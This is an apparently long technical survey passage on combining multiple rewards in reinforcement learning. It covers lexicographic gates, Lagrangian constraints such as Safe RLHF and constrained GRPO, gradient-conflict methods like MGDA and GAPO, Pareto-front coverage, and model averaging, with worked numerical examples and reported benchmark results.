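A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, ranks outputs by the most important component and uses the next one only to break ties. The film studio that always puts the right face first has such preferences, and no single reward's average can represent them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops the theory using an ordered list of utilities instead of one number. It shows that some convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning still hold, including that there is one fixed policy that is optimal from every starting point.

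A single number can rank individual outputs by the main score first and the secondary score second, if the main score moves in steps and the secondary reward is smaller than one step. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) does this to train without answer keys. Responses that agree with the majority answer get 1 and the others get 0. An auxiliary score can change the reward by at most 0.05, so a response that disagrees with the majority can't outscore one that agrees.

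A reward described as lexicographic can still favor ideas that miss primary items. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to write research ideas, describes its reward this way. Its checklist has five primary items and four secondary ones, each worth a point. An idea that meets at least four primary items earns the number of primary items met, and any other idea earns the total number of items met. An idea that satisfies the whole checklist therefore earns 5, while one that misses two primary items and meets everything else earns 7. The second rule is meant to give a denser signal early in training, but the formula can reward the model for staying below the threshold.

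Normalization can undo even a correctly built priority. When every rollout in a group is correct, only the secondary reward varies, and standardizing enlarges even small differences in it. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GDPO and eight rollouts. If all eight are correct and one has a length score just 0.01 below the others, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 before the batch-wide step. If four are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.87, a smaller penalty than the slightly longer correct answer received. Toward the end of one of the paper's training runs, every answer was correct in 16% of the mathematics groups used for updates.

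Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing, with a gated length reward for each task and a second gated reward for writing. Removing the gated rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Their method, CONCUR, keeps the gated rewards but adjusts their standardized scores as little as possible so that a rollout with a higher main score never gets a lower secondary score, and rollouts with a perfect main score get equal secondary scores. The default version scored 48.8 in mathematics and 68.6 in writing, compared with 41.3 and 62.3 for GDPO.

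The gain in mathematics has a drawback. Shorter correct answers no longer get any extra reward, and the average length reward of correct answers fell during training. A developer who gates length to make correct answers shorter, as Liu and colleagues did, may prefer the ordinary gate. The first condition can also be too strict, because a tiny lead in the main score outranks any difference in the secondary one, even if the main score comes from an imprecise judge.

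### Wrong verdicts

A gate increases the effect of the gating verifier's mistakes. Suppose correctness and brevity are worth one point each. A mistake about whether a short answer is correct then changes its reward by one point under a plain sum and by two under a gate. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, the answer earns 1 under the sum or 0 under the gate, instead of 2. If it accepts a wrong answer, the answer earns 2 under either formula, instead of 1 under the sum or 0 under the gate. False rejections also accumulate across gates. If three checks each independently reject 5% of good clips, about 14% of good clips earn nothing.

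Even rule-based checks make such mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that these checks can be too conservative, especially for answers that are hard to verify, and recommends keeping the rule as an anchor while adding graded scores from a reward model. With the majority vote in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, if most rollouts agree on a wrong answer, the correct ones count as failures, and the auxiliary reward ranks the wrong ones against each other.

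The choice of gating verifier is therefore worth testing. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each component alone and pick the component that changes the model's outputs least, because an easily exploited reward tends to pull a model toward strange outputs. This led them to pick correctness in every setting they tried. They acknowledge that a small change does not prove a reward measures what the developer wants, and that the method assumes one component should take priority.

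The threshold also needs testing. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) examines a humanoid robot whose training moved to a harder level whenever it passed a gate. The seven promotions came 41 to 44 iterations apart, about as often as the rules allowed (one about every 41.7 iterations). The gate had never blocked a promotion, so it worked as a timer and revealed nothing about the robot's skill. Another threshold required a foot to be in the air for 50% of its swing, but the reference motion reached only about 30% at that level of difficulty. The paper recommends logging blocked promotions and checking that the reference motion passes before training begins. For a video generator, the equivalent check is to run real footage through the physics verifier before setting a gate at 0.7.

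## Thresholds and multipliers in place of fixed weights

A gate applies its threshold to each output separately, while a constraint applies one to the policy's results over many outputs, such as the share of clips in which the face changes. With a constraint, training adjusts the weight on the constrained reward component until the policy meets the threshold.

The designer chooses one component as the main reward R and sets a limit d for each of the others. It is easiest to write the others as costs, which should stay low. For example, a clip with the wrong face might have a cost of 1 and any other clip a cost of 0. With n costs C_1 to C_n, the problem is to

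maximize average(R) subject to average(C_k) ≤ d_k for every k

The usual method gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier λ_k, which can't be negative, and combines everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = average(R) − λ_1 (average(C_1) − d_1) − … − λ_n (average(C_n) − d_n)

Training changes the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it. For a multiplier, this means the following update after each batch, where η is a step size:

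λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η (average(C_k) − d_k))

Suppose the limit is 0.01, 20% of clips violate it at first, the step size is 1 and the multiplier starts at zero. If the violation rate then falls as shown, the first three updates are:

| Update | Violation rate | Change | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | +0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.10 | +0.09 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 0.275 |

After the second update, a violation lowers a clip's reward by 0.28. Once the violation rate falls below the limit, the penalty shrinks and the main reward regains influence. With a limit as strict as 0.01, this happens slowly, because the rate can be far above the limit but never more than 0.01 below it. Even if violations stopped, the multiplier would need nine more updates to return to 0.19.

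Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process, and Eitan Altman published a book about it in 1999. Two papers from October 2023 applied it to language models with learned rewards. One of them, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), used thresholds to keep training from pushing a reward too high. The model was GPT-2, trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, a separate evaluation score for the quality and diversity of the text first rose and then fell.

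Moskovitz and colleagues set the thresholds at these turning points. In their best version, the model had to bring both rewards to their thresholds while otherwise staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2. The multipliers could also become negative, which pushed a reward back down after it had passed its threshold. This version scored higher than a weighted sum whose weights came from the best of ten initial runs, and its performance held up better when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the method needs accurate ones. Finding them required using the evaluation score, so that score was no longer a fully independent check.

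### An average or a share of failures

A constraint protects only the quantity it limits. Take policies A (1.0 on physics, 0.2 on identity), B (0.2 and 1.0) and C (0.55 on both) again, with physics as the main reward and a required average of at least 0.5 for identity. The best policy makes 62.5% of its videos like A's and 37.5% like B's. Its average identity score is 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1.0 = 0.5, which meets the requirement, and its average physics score is 0.70, compared with 0.55 for C. But five of every eight videos score only 0.2 on identity.

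Suppose the designer instead allows at most 1% of videos to score below 0.5 on identity. Every A clip scores below 0.5, so A can supply only 1% of the videos. C supplies the other 99% because it has better physics than B.

This result is mostly due to the pass-or-fail cost. With that cost, a fixed penalty above 0.45 would also select C. At a penalty of 0.5, an A clip earns 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a C clip earns 0.55. With the multiplier, the designer doesn't have to find a large enough penalty in advance.

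In *Safe RLHF* (October 2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues trained a language model with a learned reward for helpfulness and a learned cost for harm, with zero cost marking the boundary between safe and unsafe. They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but ordinary reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also added new human labels, and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the drop was not due to the multiplier alone. A narrower experiment compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided this but produced smaller improvements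 than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) identified a weakness of the average, which they call "safety compensation", in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has 5, the average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. This is a masked loss inside a single component, because an extremely safe answer to one prompt makes up for a harmful answer to another.

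Their remedy is to count every negative cost as zero, so that only unsafe responses affect the average. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the limit on average, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the ordinary constraint did not make it safer, but training with the modified cost reduced the number of unsafe responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors to *Safe RLHF* that change the constraint. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

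### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper from February 2026, brought multipliers to GRPO. They use only pass-or-fail costs, so each limit is simply a permitted rate of violations. Their multipliers and the weight of the main reward, λ_R, always add up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_R) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

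Training adjusts the numbers z_k, and raising one of them takes weight away from everything else. One constraint can therefore dominate the update if necessary, but no multiplier can grow without limit. The total for a rollout is

S = λ_R R − λ_1 C_1 − … − λ_n C_n

The simplest way to use this total in GRPO is to standardize it within the group. But this divides every term by the standard deviation of the total, which depends on all the multipliers. Raising one multiplier therefore changes the effective weights of all the other terms.

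For example, suppose a driving model has three uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 0.1 for progress, 0.5 for leaving the road and 0.25 for collisions. To isolate the effect of the division, let the multipliers vary freely instead of adding up to 1. If too many rollouts leave the road and that multiplier rises from 0.2 to 1, the effective weights change as follows:

| Component | Multiplier | Effective weight | New multiplier | New effective weight |
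|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Leaving the road | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Collisions | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Collisions have lost 70% of their influence, although their multiplier has not changed. The multiplier for leaving the road increased fivefold, but the influence of leaving the road rose by less than 50%.

Within this group, progress still has twice the influence of collisions, because the division scales both equally. But the divisor differs between groups. On a prompt where every rollout stays on the road, the effective weight of collisions is 0.45 regardless of the road multiplier. The same multipliers therefore have different effects in different scenes, which makes it harder for the multiplier updates to bring a violation rate to its limit.

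The fix is to standardize each component separately before applying the multipliers, as MO-GRPO and GDPO do before adding the components. In the example, collisions would then keep a weight of 0.2 when the road multiplier rises. Girgis and colleagues show that the only remaining link between the weights in their own system is that they must add up to 1.

The fix also brings the large penalties that separate standardization gives to rare failures, including false alarms. Under a strict limit, most groups contain no violations and so provide no information about the constraint. At a violation rate of 1%, this is true of about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts.

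Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders on a simulated 10-by-10 grid where a fifth of the squares were lava. An agent had to reach a goal and stop to recharge before its battery ran low. The limit on each violation rate, for lava and for low battery, was 0.01. When the researchers standardized the total, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they standardized each component first, the rates rose toward the limits and the results varied less between runs.

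Having fewer violations than the limit allows is not a safety failure, but it can reduce performance. In a variant with a looser battery limit of 0.1, the agent trained on the standardized total often failed to reach the goal. Fixed weights had a similar problem when the total was standardized. Even a weight of 0.01 on lava reduced lava visits nearly to their minimum, so larger weights could reduce them only slightly more.

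### The driving test

The main experiment used NAVSIM-v2, a simulated driving benchmark. The model, which has 3 billion parameters and can process images, planned the next four seconds of driving. It learned first from recorded human driving, then through reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes.

The benchmark's overall score for a scene is a product. Four pass-or-fail checks cover collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and failing any of them makes the score zero. A weighted average of progress, comfort, lane keeping and time to collision multiplies the result. Girgis and colleagues used this average as the main reward and required the first three checks to succeed at least 99% of the time. (The model almost always obeyed traffic lights already.)

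They compared this with fixed weights, with the overall score itself as the reward, and with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, is an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict rewards instead of comparing rollouts within a group. The results for stage 1, which consists of real scenes, were:

| Training | Collisions avoided | In drivable area | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
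| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights, total standardized | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Equal weights, components standardized | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Tuned weights, total standardized | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 |
| Tuned weights, components standardized | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Overall score (product) as reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
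| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| Constraints, total standardized | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constraints, components standardized | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With equal weights, the model made much more progress but left the drivable area far more often. Progress makes up only 5/16 of the weighted average, which in turn has a weight of 0.25, so the gain in progress added about 0.01 to the reward. The extra departures from the drivable area subtracted 0.04. The reward itself probably fell on these scenes, so the change was probably more than a trade between components at the rate the reward sets.

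Normalization is a likely cause. When no rollout for a scene breaks a rule, only the driving-quality average varies, and standardizing the total cancels its weight. The results with tuned weights, 0.8 for the drivable area and 0.05 for driving quality, are consistent with this. These weights raised the drivable-area score only from 0.625 to 0.643 with the total standardized, but from 0.661 to 0.765 with the components standardized separately.

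Even 0.765 is lower than the 0.789 before reinforcement learning, although four fifths of the weight was on this one check. With constraints, the score rose to 0.928. Unlike fixed weights, the multipliers change during training, so they could put almost all the weight on the drivable area early and move it elsewhere later. At about step 2,500, the model was staying in the drivable area often enough but had begun to collide more, and the collision multiplier rose sharply.

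Constraints accounted for most of the improvement. With the total standardized, they brought the overall score to 0.743, and standardizing the components first added another 0.03. That change mattered more in stage 2, where the car starts from a disturbed position in a synthetic scene, and it raised the overall score there from 0.436 to 0.516. PPO-Lagrangian scored slightly higher in stage 2, at 0.536.

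The constrained model's progress fell from 0.836 to 0.796. It also missed its 99% targets on the test scenes, avoiding collisions in 95.7% of them and staying in the drivable area in 92.8%. The product reward, which treats the rules most strictly, scored below the model's starting point. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to lost information, because a rollout that breaks one rule gets the same score of zero as one that breaks all of them.

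### Short answers to mathematics problems

The same paper tested constraints on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The main reward favored short answers, while the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The limits for format and integers were 99% at every model size, but the limit for correctness was 75% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest.

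| Model size | Method | Correct | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 347 |
| | GDPO | 62.9% | 297 |
| | Constraints, total standardized | 64.0% | 247 |
| | Constraints, components standardized | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3 billion | PPO-Lagrangian | 64.2% | 753 |
| | GDPO | 77.0% | 330 |
| | Constraints, total standardized | 75.1% | 335 |
| | Constraints, components standardized | 80.2% | 350 |
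| 7 billion | PPO-Lagrangian | 89.1% | 328 |
| | GDPO | 76.8% | 127 |
| | Constraints, total standardized | 73.1% | 120 |
| | Constraints, components standardized | 88.7% | 257 |

Under GDPO, the model with 7 billion parameters was no more accurate than the one with 3 billion, because it had learned to answer in 127 tokens. The constraint on correctness largely prevented this when the components were standardized first, but when the total was standardized instead, the largest model was even less accurate than under GDPO. Other weights or a gate on length might have preserved accuracy under GDPO.

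PPO-Lagrangian was 0.4 percentage points more accurate at the largest size, but its answers were longer and it required training the additional prediction model. It was clearly less accurate at the two smaller sizes.

The models met all the correctness limits on the training problems but none on the test problems, where the largest model reached 88.7% instead of 95% and the middle one 80.2% instead of 90%. Such a constraint applies to the data used in training, so developers need to test separately whether the policy also meets it on other data.

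### Fixed and moving weights

The Lagrangian is still a weighted sum, so at any given step the policy update is the same as it would be with the current multipliers as fixed weights. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue for constraints in *Position*, accept this and note that fixed weights are the special case in which the multipliers' step size is zero. They argue that the two methods differ in what the designer has to specify. A badly chosen weight makes training aim for the wrong tradeoff, while a badly chosen step size makes it solve the right problem slowly or inaccurately.

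Ramirez and colleagues demonstrated this on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of the target. When the same 20 values served as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but such searches take time. In another of their examples, finding a weight that made half of a network's parameters zero took seven complete training runs, whereas a multiplier can reach that target in one.

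In some problems, weights that change during training can also lead to solutions that no fixed weights select. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example with a number x between 0 and π/2. The task is to minimize cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit, such as 0.5. If sin(x) is added to the objective with a fixed weight below 1, the best choice is x = π/2, which violates the limit. If the weight is above 1, the best choice is x = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos(x). The right answer for this limit is x ≈ 0.52.

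The ordinary multiplier update also fails on this problem, because it never settles. Damping fixes this by making the multiplier depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated total. The damped version found the correct answer at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tried.

If policies can randomize, the solution to the constrained problem is always among the best policies for some set of multipliers. Many other policies may score equally well under those multipliers, as A, B and their mixtures do at equal weights. So if average identity must be at least 0.5, the multiplier on identity tends to move back and forth around 1. The policy produces A clips until the shortfall in identity pushes the multiplier up, then B clips until the multiplier falls again.

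In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) studied this behavior in a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another place. They proved that, under standard assumptions, the switching meets such limits on average over time. But the policy at any one moment may violate them, so a developer who keeps the last policy from training may get one that never visits one of the two required regions. They therefore keep updating the multipliers after training and give them to the policy as an input. This suits a patrolling robot, since only its total time in each region matters, but does little for a viewer who receives a single video.

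The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model removes the tie. If the reference model makes A and B clips equally often and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, a multiplier of about 0.94 makes the mixture with 62.5% A clips the only best policy. A fixed weight of the same size would lead to the same policy. The objection is therefore right about where training ends in this case, but the multiplier method finds a weight that the designer could hardly have guessed.

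### Setting limits and meeting them

Multiplier methods often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate, according to Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025). Strict limits make this worse because it is hard to measure whether a policy meets them. Each update in the grid experiment used 64 episodes. If the limit is 1% and the policy violates the constraint in exactly 1% of episodes, about 53% of batches contain no violation and the rest have a violation rate of at least 1.6%. The multiplier therefore moves after every batch, even though the policy is exactly at the limit.

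Developers have several ways to stabilize training with multipliers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) updates the multiplier using a moving average of the cost. Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multipliers within fixed bounds and let them respond quickly to new measurements, because otherwise a multiplier stayed high too long after the policy had met its constraint. Their method guaranteed convergence only for the average of all the policies during training, and only under idealized conditions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the harder problem of making the final policy converge.

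A limit may also be impossible to meet. If a small model can solve at most 75% of the problems and the limit requires 95%, the limit is never met and its multiplier keeps rising. When all the weights add up to 1, this multiplier eventually takes nearly all of the weight, leaving the main reward and the other limits with little influence. Girgis and colleagues warn that one such limit can halt progress on everything else. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is at least a useful warning of this problem.

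Girgis and colleagues set each model's correctness limit according to its ability, so that no limit would be impossible to meet. This is sensible for training, but the 75% limit therefore reflects a judgment about what the smallest model could do, not about how many wrong answers a user should accept. Deciding how many errors to accept is a value judgment. For example, no measurement of a model can show whether it is acceptable for 1% of its videos to show the wrong face.

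Ramirez and colleagues see an advantage in having to state such a number. Lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit from 1% to 5% visibly relaxes the requirement, and others can object. This holds only if the developer publishes the limit and does not tune it to make the results look good. Agnihotri describes the thresholds in his method for language models as tunable, and Moskovitz and colleagues searched for thresholds that improved an evaluation score.

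The choice of which component to maximize is also a value judgment, since a policy gains nothing from doing better than a limit requires. In the mathematics experiment, once a model reached its correctness limit, training rewarded it only for shortening its answers. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements and penalties for preferences. By that rule, correctness is a poor candidate for a constraint, because a correct answer is still worth more than a wrong one even when 95% of answers are already correct. Girgis and colleagues say they still value correctness beyond the limit, which they set to keep the model from sacrificing accuracy for brevity.

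## Pareto methods and separately trained models

A designer who sets weights or limits has to state a preference before training. Some methods postpone this choice by working with the gradients of the separate objectives or by mapping the Pareto front. Others train a separate model for each reward and combine the models afterward.

### Conflicting gradients

An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. Two gradients conflict if their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is negative. A small step along either gradient then lowers the other objective.

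Suppose a video generator has only two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for physics and (−1, 1) for identity. Their dot product is 4 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −3, which is negative, so the gradients conflict. Adding them gives the update (3, 2). The dot product of an update with an objective's gradient shows how that objective changes. Here, the update raises physics by 14 and lowers identity by 1.

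Gradient projection removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as "gradient surgery", or PCGrad. For the physics gradient g_P and the identity gradient g_I, the calculation is

g_P − (g_P · g_I / ‖g_I‖²) g_I = (4, 1) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5)

The result is perpendicular to the identity gradient, so following it no longer harms identity. The same calculation turns the identity gradient into about (−0.29, 1.18), and the two adjusted gradients add up to (2.21, 3.68).

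The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2009, instead looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

minimize ‖α g_P + (1 − α) g_I‖² over α between 0 and 1

Here the best α is 0.2, which gives the update (0, 1).

| Method | Update | Change in physics | Change in identity | Share of weight on physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
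| Plain sum | (3, 2) | +14 | −1 | 50% |
| Projection | (2.21, 3.68) | +12.5 | +1.47 | 32% |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 | 20% |

All three updates are weighted sums of the original gradients, as the last column shows. Projection and MGDA differ from ordinary weighting because they recalculate the weights at every step. MGDA improves all objectives with nonzero weight at the same rate, and it tends to favor the objective with the shortest gradient, which here is identity.

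### Where MGDA stops

Désidéri proved that the shortest vector is either a direction that improves every objective or zero. If it is zero, the model is Pareto stationary, meaning no small change to its parameters would improve all objectives at once. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that every Pareto-optimal solution is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary solution may not be Pareto optimal. A very different set of parameters could still be better on every objective.

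Saturation can also make a model Pareto stationary. If every clip gets the same physics score, the physics gradient is zero. The shortest vector is then zero too, and MGDA stops even if the faces could still improve without lowering the physics score.

Even when MGDA reaches the front, the point it reaches depends on where training starts, not on what the user prefers. In the earlier example, generator P scores 0.9 on physics and 0.5 on identity, Q scores 0.7 on both, and S scores 0.6 on both. Equal improvements on both rewards lead from S to Q, but they lead to P if training starts from 0.8 on physics and 0.4 on identity. A user who starts from S but prefers P cannot get there with MGDA, because identity would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.5. MGDA's guarantees also assume exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates each gradient from a limited number of rollouts.

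### What GAPO and PAMA measured

Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before finding their shortest combination. Objectives with longer gradients then improve faster. In the example, dividing by the length makes physics improve 2.9 times as fast as identity. Li and colleagues treat a long gradient as a sign that an objective still needs improvement, but the gradient may be long only because the reward has a wider scale.

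With two objectives, dividing each gradient by its length gives both a length of 1, so their shortest combination is always the plain average. This version of GAPO therefore weights the two objectives equally after normalization, much like GDPO, except that it normalizes gradients instead of scores.

The experiment trained Mistral-7B, a language model, on learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The results on the test prompts from the training collection were:

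| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF (constraint) | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

The reward models used in training also produced these scores. GAPO also did better than Safe RLHF in a separate comparison judged by GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the safety limit, so the multiplier fell quickly and harmlessness hardly improved. A constraint is meant only to keep the model within the limit, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in goals.

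A second version, P-GAPO, multiplies the normalized gradients by weights that express the user's preference. It usually beat a weighted sum of rewards at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but was slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO is also a weighted sum, so its gains come from normalizing the gradients.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that chooses weights without comparing gradients. PAMA replaces every negative advantage with zero, then chooses the weights by minimizing an upper bound that depends only on the advantages. This has a simple solution, in which the combined advantage is the smallest of the separate ones. An output therefore contributes to the training signal only if it is better than expected on every objective.

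That rule can discard useful information. None of the four clips of the milk video is above average on all three scores, so PAMA would get no training signal from the group if the standardized scores were used as advantages. But clip B beats clip D on all three scores, so making B more likely and D less likely would improve every objective. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their proof applies to the objectives with negative advantages removed, so it does not rule out this case.

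The PAMA experiments used three language models, rewarding GPT-2 for positive and long film reviews, GPT-2 XL for funny and long responses, and LLaMA-2 7B for harmless and long responses. In the training curves, PAMA generally reached higher rewards than a fixed weighted sum or MGDA-UB, an approximation of MGDA. On GPT-2 XL, the weighted sum increased the length reward but hardly improved humor, while training with MGDA-UB lowered both rewards. Every test paired length with another quality, and a long review can easily be positive too, so these results are little evidence of how PAMA handles objectives that strongly conflict.

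### The cost for large video models

He and Maghsudi consider MGDA infeasible for large models. Finding its weights takes about n²d operations for n objectives and d parameters, or a trillion for 10 objectives and 10 billion parameters. They contrast this with 10 steps for PAMA. The practical difference is smaller than this comparison suggests, because computing one gradient for a 1,000-token text already takes tens of trillions of operations in a model of that size.

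The separate gradients are a bigger problem. Ordinary training combines the rewards and calculates one gradient, while MGDA calculates one per objective and must store them all. For a video generator with 14 billion parameters and three rewards, the gradients would fill 84 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Each noise-removal step used in training would also need three gradient calculations instead of one.

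Developers can avoid most of the extra memory use by training only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the rest of the model stays fixed, but the extra calculations remain. Li and colleagues saved memory by using only the last layer's gradients to choose the weights. Even with exact gradients, the resulting update is guaranteed to improve both objectives only with respect to that layer.

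### Covering the whole front

A developer who wants several models to choose from can train each with different weights. To keep the models from clustering on one part of the front, SURF, the method that Jiang and colleagues published in May 2026, moves the weights:

1. Train one model at each of several evenly spaced weights for a short time.
2. Measure the models' scores and add up the straight-line distances between neighbors on the front.
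3. Choose new weights that should divide the total distance into equal parts, and continue training each model with its new weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

In the earlier example of A and B clips with a penalty of strength 0.1, the weights would move as follows if the average scores define the distance:

| Evenly spaced weight on physics | Share of A clips | Adjusted weight | Share of A clips |
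|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.43 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 0.57 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Users can also state a preference as a position on the front, such as a quarter of the way from one end, and let SURF find the weight.

In a simulated task that trades treasure value against travel time, the largest gap between neighboring solutions was 17.2 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 1.45 times with SURF. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of a small language model to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the source. There, SURF reduced the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest from 5.9 to 2.9, but the 2.9 had a standard deviation of 5.4. Both experiments had only two objectives. With three, the front is usually a surface, and covering it evenly takes many more models.

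A preference-conditioned model takes the reward weights as an input, so a single model can replace many separately trained ones. During training, the system draws weights at random, and the model learns to act according to the weights it receives. A user can then change the weights without retraining.

Such a network may learn to ignore the weights and behave the same way for all of them. When Ambadkar and colleagues tested earlier methods on a simulated humanoid robot, several found only one or two useful solutions. The researchers also found that the gradients of different objectives opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps on continuous control tasks. Their method adds a penalty unless behavior changes in proportion to the weights. Without the penalty, the Pareto front for the humanoid task shrank to a single point. But sometimes the same behavior is best for many different weights,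 such as when a front has sharp corners, and the penalty then pushes the model away from that behavior.

SURF's main version and the method by Ambadkar and colleagues make the Pareto front easier to explore, but both still use weighted sums, so they are still limited by the front's shape.

A front gives a decision-maker information that a single model can't. Someone who sees only generator S cannot tell whether a better model was possible. Comparing S with P and Q shows that S can be improved without lowering any score, and that choosing P over Q raises the physics score by 0.2 and lowers the identity score by 0.2. If the identity score fell by only 0.02, many users would choose P. But the front includes only the models that training found, and it doesn't show losses in qualities that weren't scored.

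### Averaging separately trained models

Rewarded soups, a method that Ramé, Couairon and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains one model per reward from a common starting point and then averages the models' parameters. With θ_P and θ_I for the parameters of the physics and identity models, the combined model is

θ = λ θ_P + (1 − λ) θ_I

Developers can try many values of λ without further training. But averaging the two specialists' parameters does not average their behavior, and it can produce a poor model if those parameters differ greatly.

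A single round of averaging did poorly in later comparisons. In Li and colleagues' test of helpfulness and harmlessness, both P-GAPO and weighted rewards produced fronts that completely dominated the front from rewarded soups. Jiang and colleagues found that averaging in the treasure task produced solutions that were almost perfectly evenly spaced but not on the Pareto front.

*MapReduce LoRA* (2025) alternates between training one adapter per reward and averaging the adapters. The results for HunyuanVideo, a video generator, were:

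| Version | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.25 | 0.95 |
| Trained on motion quality only | 3.80 | 1.66 |
| First average | 4.13 | 1.43 |
| Second average | 4.52 | 1.67 |
| Third average | 4.81 | 1.81 |

The third average scored higher on motion than the specialist did, but each round also added training. The two rewards may not conflict much, since training on motion alone also improved visual quality.

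An adjustable average also lets developers check other qualities before choosing a mixture. *AR-CoPO* (2026) combined two adapters for a video generator, one more strongly optimized for the reward. As that adapter's share grew, the reward model's score rose from 7.61 to 8.33, but the score on VBench, which was not part of the reward, fell from 82.45 to 81.99. The developers therefore accepted only mixtures that improved both scores over the original generator.

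### Mixing policies

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (July 2026) combine the outputs of several policies instead of their parameters in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. They argue that merging rewards before the update makes the objectives compete, so that none improves as much as it could. Their system, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy that learns to produce outputs that fail on any reward. To choose each token, it sums the positive policies' scores for each candidate, weighted by α_1 to α_N, and subtracts the negative policy's score, weighted by γ. The α weights add up to 1 + γ.

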